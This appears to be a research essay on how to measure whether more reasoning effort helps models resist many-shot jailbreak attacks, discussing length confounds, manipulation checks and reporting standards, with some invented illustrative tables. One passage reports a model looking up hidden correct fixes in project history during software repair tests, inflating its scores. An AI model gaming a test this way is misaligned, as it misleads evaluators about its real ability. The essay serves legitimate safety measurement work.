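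In a many-shot test on sums, an unfinished answer would count as a failed attack because the model never answered 42. If higher effort made more traces hit the token limit, the attack's success rate would fall even though the user was no better off. Researchers have to count unfinished answers separately and allow enough tokens for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends that developers new to its models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

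### Why the longest traces can fail most often

The result for the top 5% and the finding that more compute makes models safer can both be true of the same data, though they seem to conflict. Suppose an experimenter runs the same 1,000 attacked sums at low effort and at high effort. On 50 of them, the attack happens to be especially confusing, so the model both reasons longer and fails more often.

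| | 950 ordinary sums | 50 confusing sums | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort: average tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 575 |
| Low effort: attack success | 20% | 60% | 22% |
| High effort: average tokens | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,300 |
| High effort: attack success | 4% | 30% | 5.3% |

Higher effort cuts the attack's overall success rate from 22% to 5.3%, and the rate falls for both the confusing sums and the others. At high effort, the attack still succeeds on 30% of the longest traces, compared with 4% of the rest, because the confusing sums cause both the long traces and the model's failures. Cutting those traces short would make the attack succeed more often, since it succeeds on 60% of the same sums at low effort.

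Pooling the two runs and sorting the answers by length would be even more misleading. The attack success rate would be 20% at 500 tokens, 6.8% at 2,000 and 30% at 8,000, as if more reasoning made the model safer up to a point and then less safe. Zaremba and colleagues write in a caption that unusually large compute "leads to more attack success", a stronger claim than their comparison supports.

Studies of ordinary problems show that this can happen. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers tended to have longer traces than its right ones on three datasets, but also that traces grew longer as problems got harder. In *Oolong*, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers also tended to have longer traces, even when the inputs were equally long, and the researchers suspected that harder questions were part of the reason. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model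 Reasoning* (2026) offers another explanation, that failed reasoning makes the trace longer. Most errors began early in the trace, and the models then kept writing plausible steps that built on the mistake.

The contents of a trace may therefore be more informative than its length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared measures of trace quality in ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. The share of steps in failed lines of reasoning predicted correctness better than length did at every level of difficulty. In a many-shot test, researchers could measure how much of the trace deals with the attacker's examples and how much with the user's question.

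Long reasoning may still sometimes do harm. To test this, researchers have to set the length themselves, as Wu and colleagues did with budget forcing and Ri and colleagues did by stopping the model from ending its reasoning.

Sorting traces by length can also make reasoning look more protective than it is. A model that accepts 42 as the answer has no multiplication left to do, so its trace may be short because the attack worked. Suppose that, at every effort setting, the model accepts 42 after 200 tokens in 30% of traces, and does the multiplication and finishes after 600 tokens in the other 70%. The attack's success rate would then be 100% among the short traces and zero among the long ones, even though raising the effort setting would leave the overall rate at 30%.

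This could affect OpenAI's heat maps, because their horizontal axis shows the compute the models spent, not the effort the researchers requested. It is unlikely to explain the whole result. The success rate also fell towards zero with the plus-1 and times-7 goals, where giving the attacker's answer takes more work than giving the right one, so successful attacks had no obvious reason to produce shorter traces. The human attacks on o1-preview avoid the problem because the researchers assigned the effort levels. More effort made the model more resistant to those attacks too, although the benefit was smaller and the attacks were of a different kind.

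### One setting, very different amounts of reasoning

In two studies of gpt-oss-20b, the effect of the effort setting on trace length depended heavily on the task. The setting made almost no difference on Hu and Wang's sums. When Fu and colleagues scattered fragments of a harmful request through 16,000 tokens of text, traces were about twelve times as long at high effort as at low effort.

| Effort (gpt-oss-20b, fragmented requests) | Average trace length | Safe answers |
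|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% |

At low effort, the traces were only about 50 words long. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort. Going from medium to high added nearly 2,000 characters of reasoning and another 16 percentage points of improvement. If Fu and colleagues had tested only medium and high, effort would have looked much less important.

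In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found that other kinds of attack on the gpt-oss models succeeded about equally often at low, medium and high effort. This could mean that the models reasoned for longer without becoming safer, or that the higher setting did not make them reason for longer. Hu and Wang measured trace lengths before drawing any conclusions for this reason. Psychologists call this a manipulation check, a test of whether the experiment changed what it was supposed to change.

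For a many-shot test, the effect of the effort setting has to be checked on the attacked prompts. Hu and Wang's sums contained no attack, so the models had little but the arithmetic to think about. In OpenAI's 22-shot trace, much of the model's reasoning was about what to do with the marked text. The effort setting may matter more when a sum comes with that kind of decision, but it could also matter less in a very long prompt. In *Oolong*, high effort improved GPT-5-nano's accuracy only on shorter inputs. Beyond 64,000 tokens, high and low effort differed little, and at 256,000 tokens high effort did slightly worse on the synthetic tasks.

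Higher effort can change what a model does as well as how long it thinks. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol software repair tasks whose correct fixes were hidden in the project's history. The model looked up the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort therefore probably came from looking up fixes rather than working them out. A better score at high effort in a many-shot test could likewise come from a change in behaviour other than more careful thought about the examples.

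### What a fair comparison has to record

Researchers should set the requested effort explicitly and record it, since the default differs between models. They should also record whether they used "pro" mode, which some of OpenAI's newer models have and which does more work at the same effort level.

They should also report the average and spread of tokens spent in each condition, with and without the attack, because a few very long traces can raise the average while most stay short. If the model uses tools, they need to add up the tokens from every step. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna did more work in total with reasoning switched off than at low effort. On tasks it solved at all effort levels, it made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

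Each condition also needs repeated runs. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to extra-high on 89 terminal tasks, the model solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. They ran each task once per level, and a separate test with four runs suggested that chance could produce reversals at about this rate.

Finally, the comparison needs both the success rate and the number of tokens used at each number of shots, as the invented results below illustrate. Each cell gives the attack's success rate and the average length of the reasoning trace.

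| Requested effort | 32 shots | 128 shots | 512 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8%, 900 tokens | 14%, 900 tokens | 20%, 900 tokens |
| High | 1%, 4,000 tokens | 4%, 2,500 tokens | 20%, 900 tokens |

As the attack got longer, the model reasoned less, until high effort produced no more reasoning than low effort. This may be why high effort no longer protected the model at 512 shots. From the success rates alone, high effort would appear only to delay the attack. For a developer who can change only the effort setting, the protection still failed at 512 shots. But the experiment didn't test 4,000 tokens of reasoning against 512 shots, and that much reasoning might have kept the success rate at 1%.

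A many-shot prompt could either shorten or lengthen a real model's reasoning, depending on whether the model dismisses the examples as a group or works through them one by one. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text shortened reasoning. In *Oolong*, where the model needed nearly all of the text, Gemini 3 Pro generally reasoned for longer when the input was longer.
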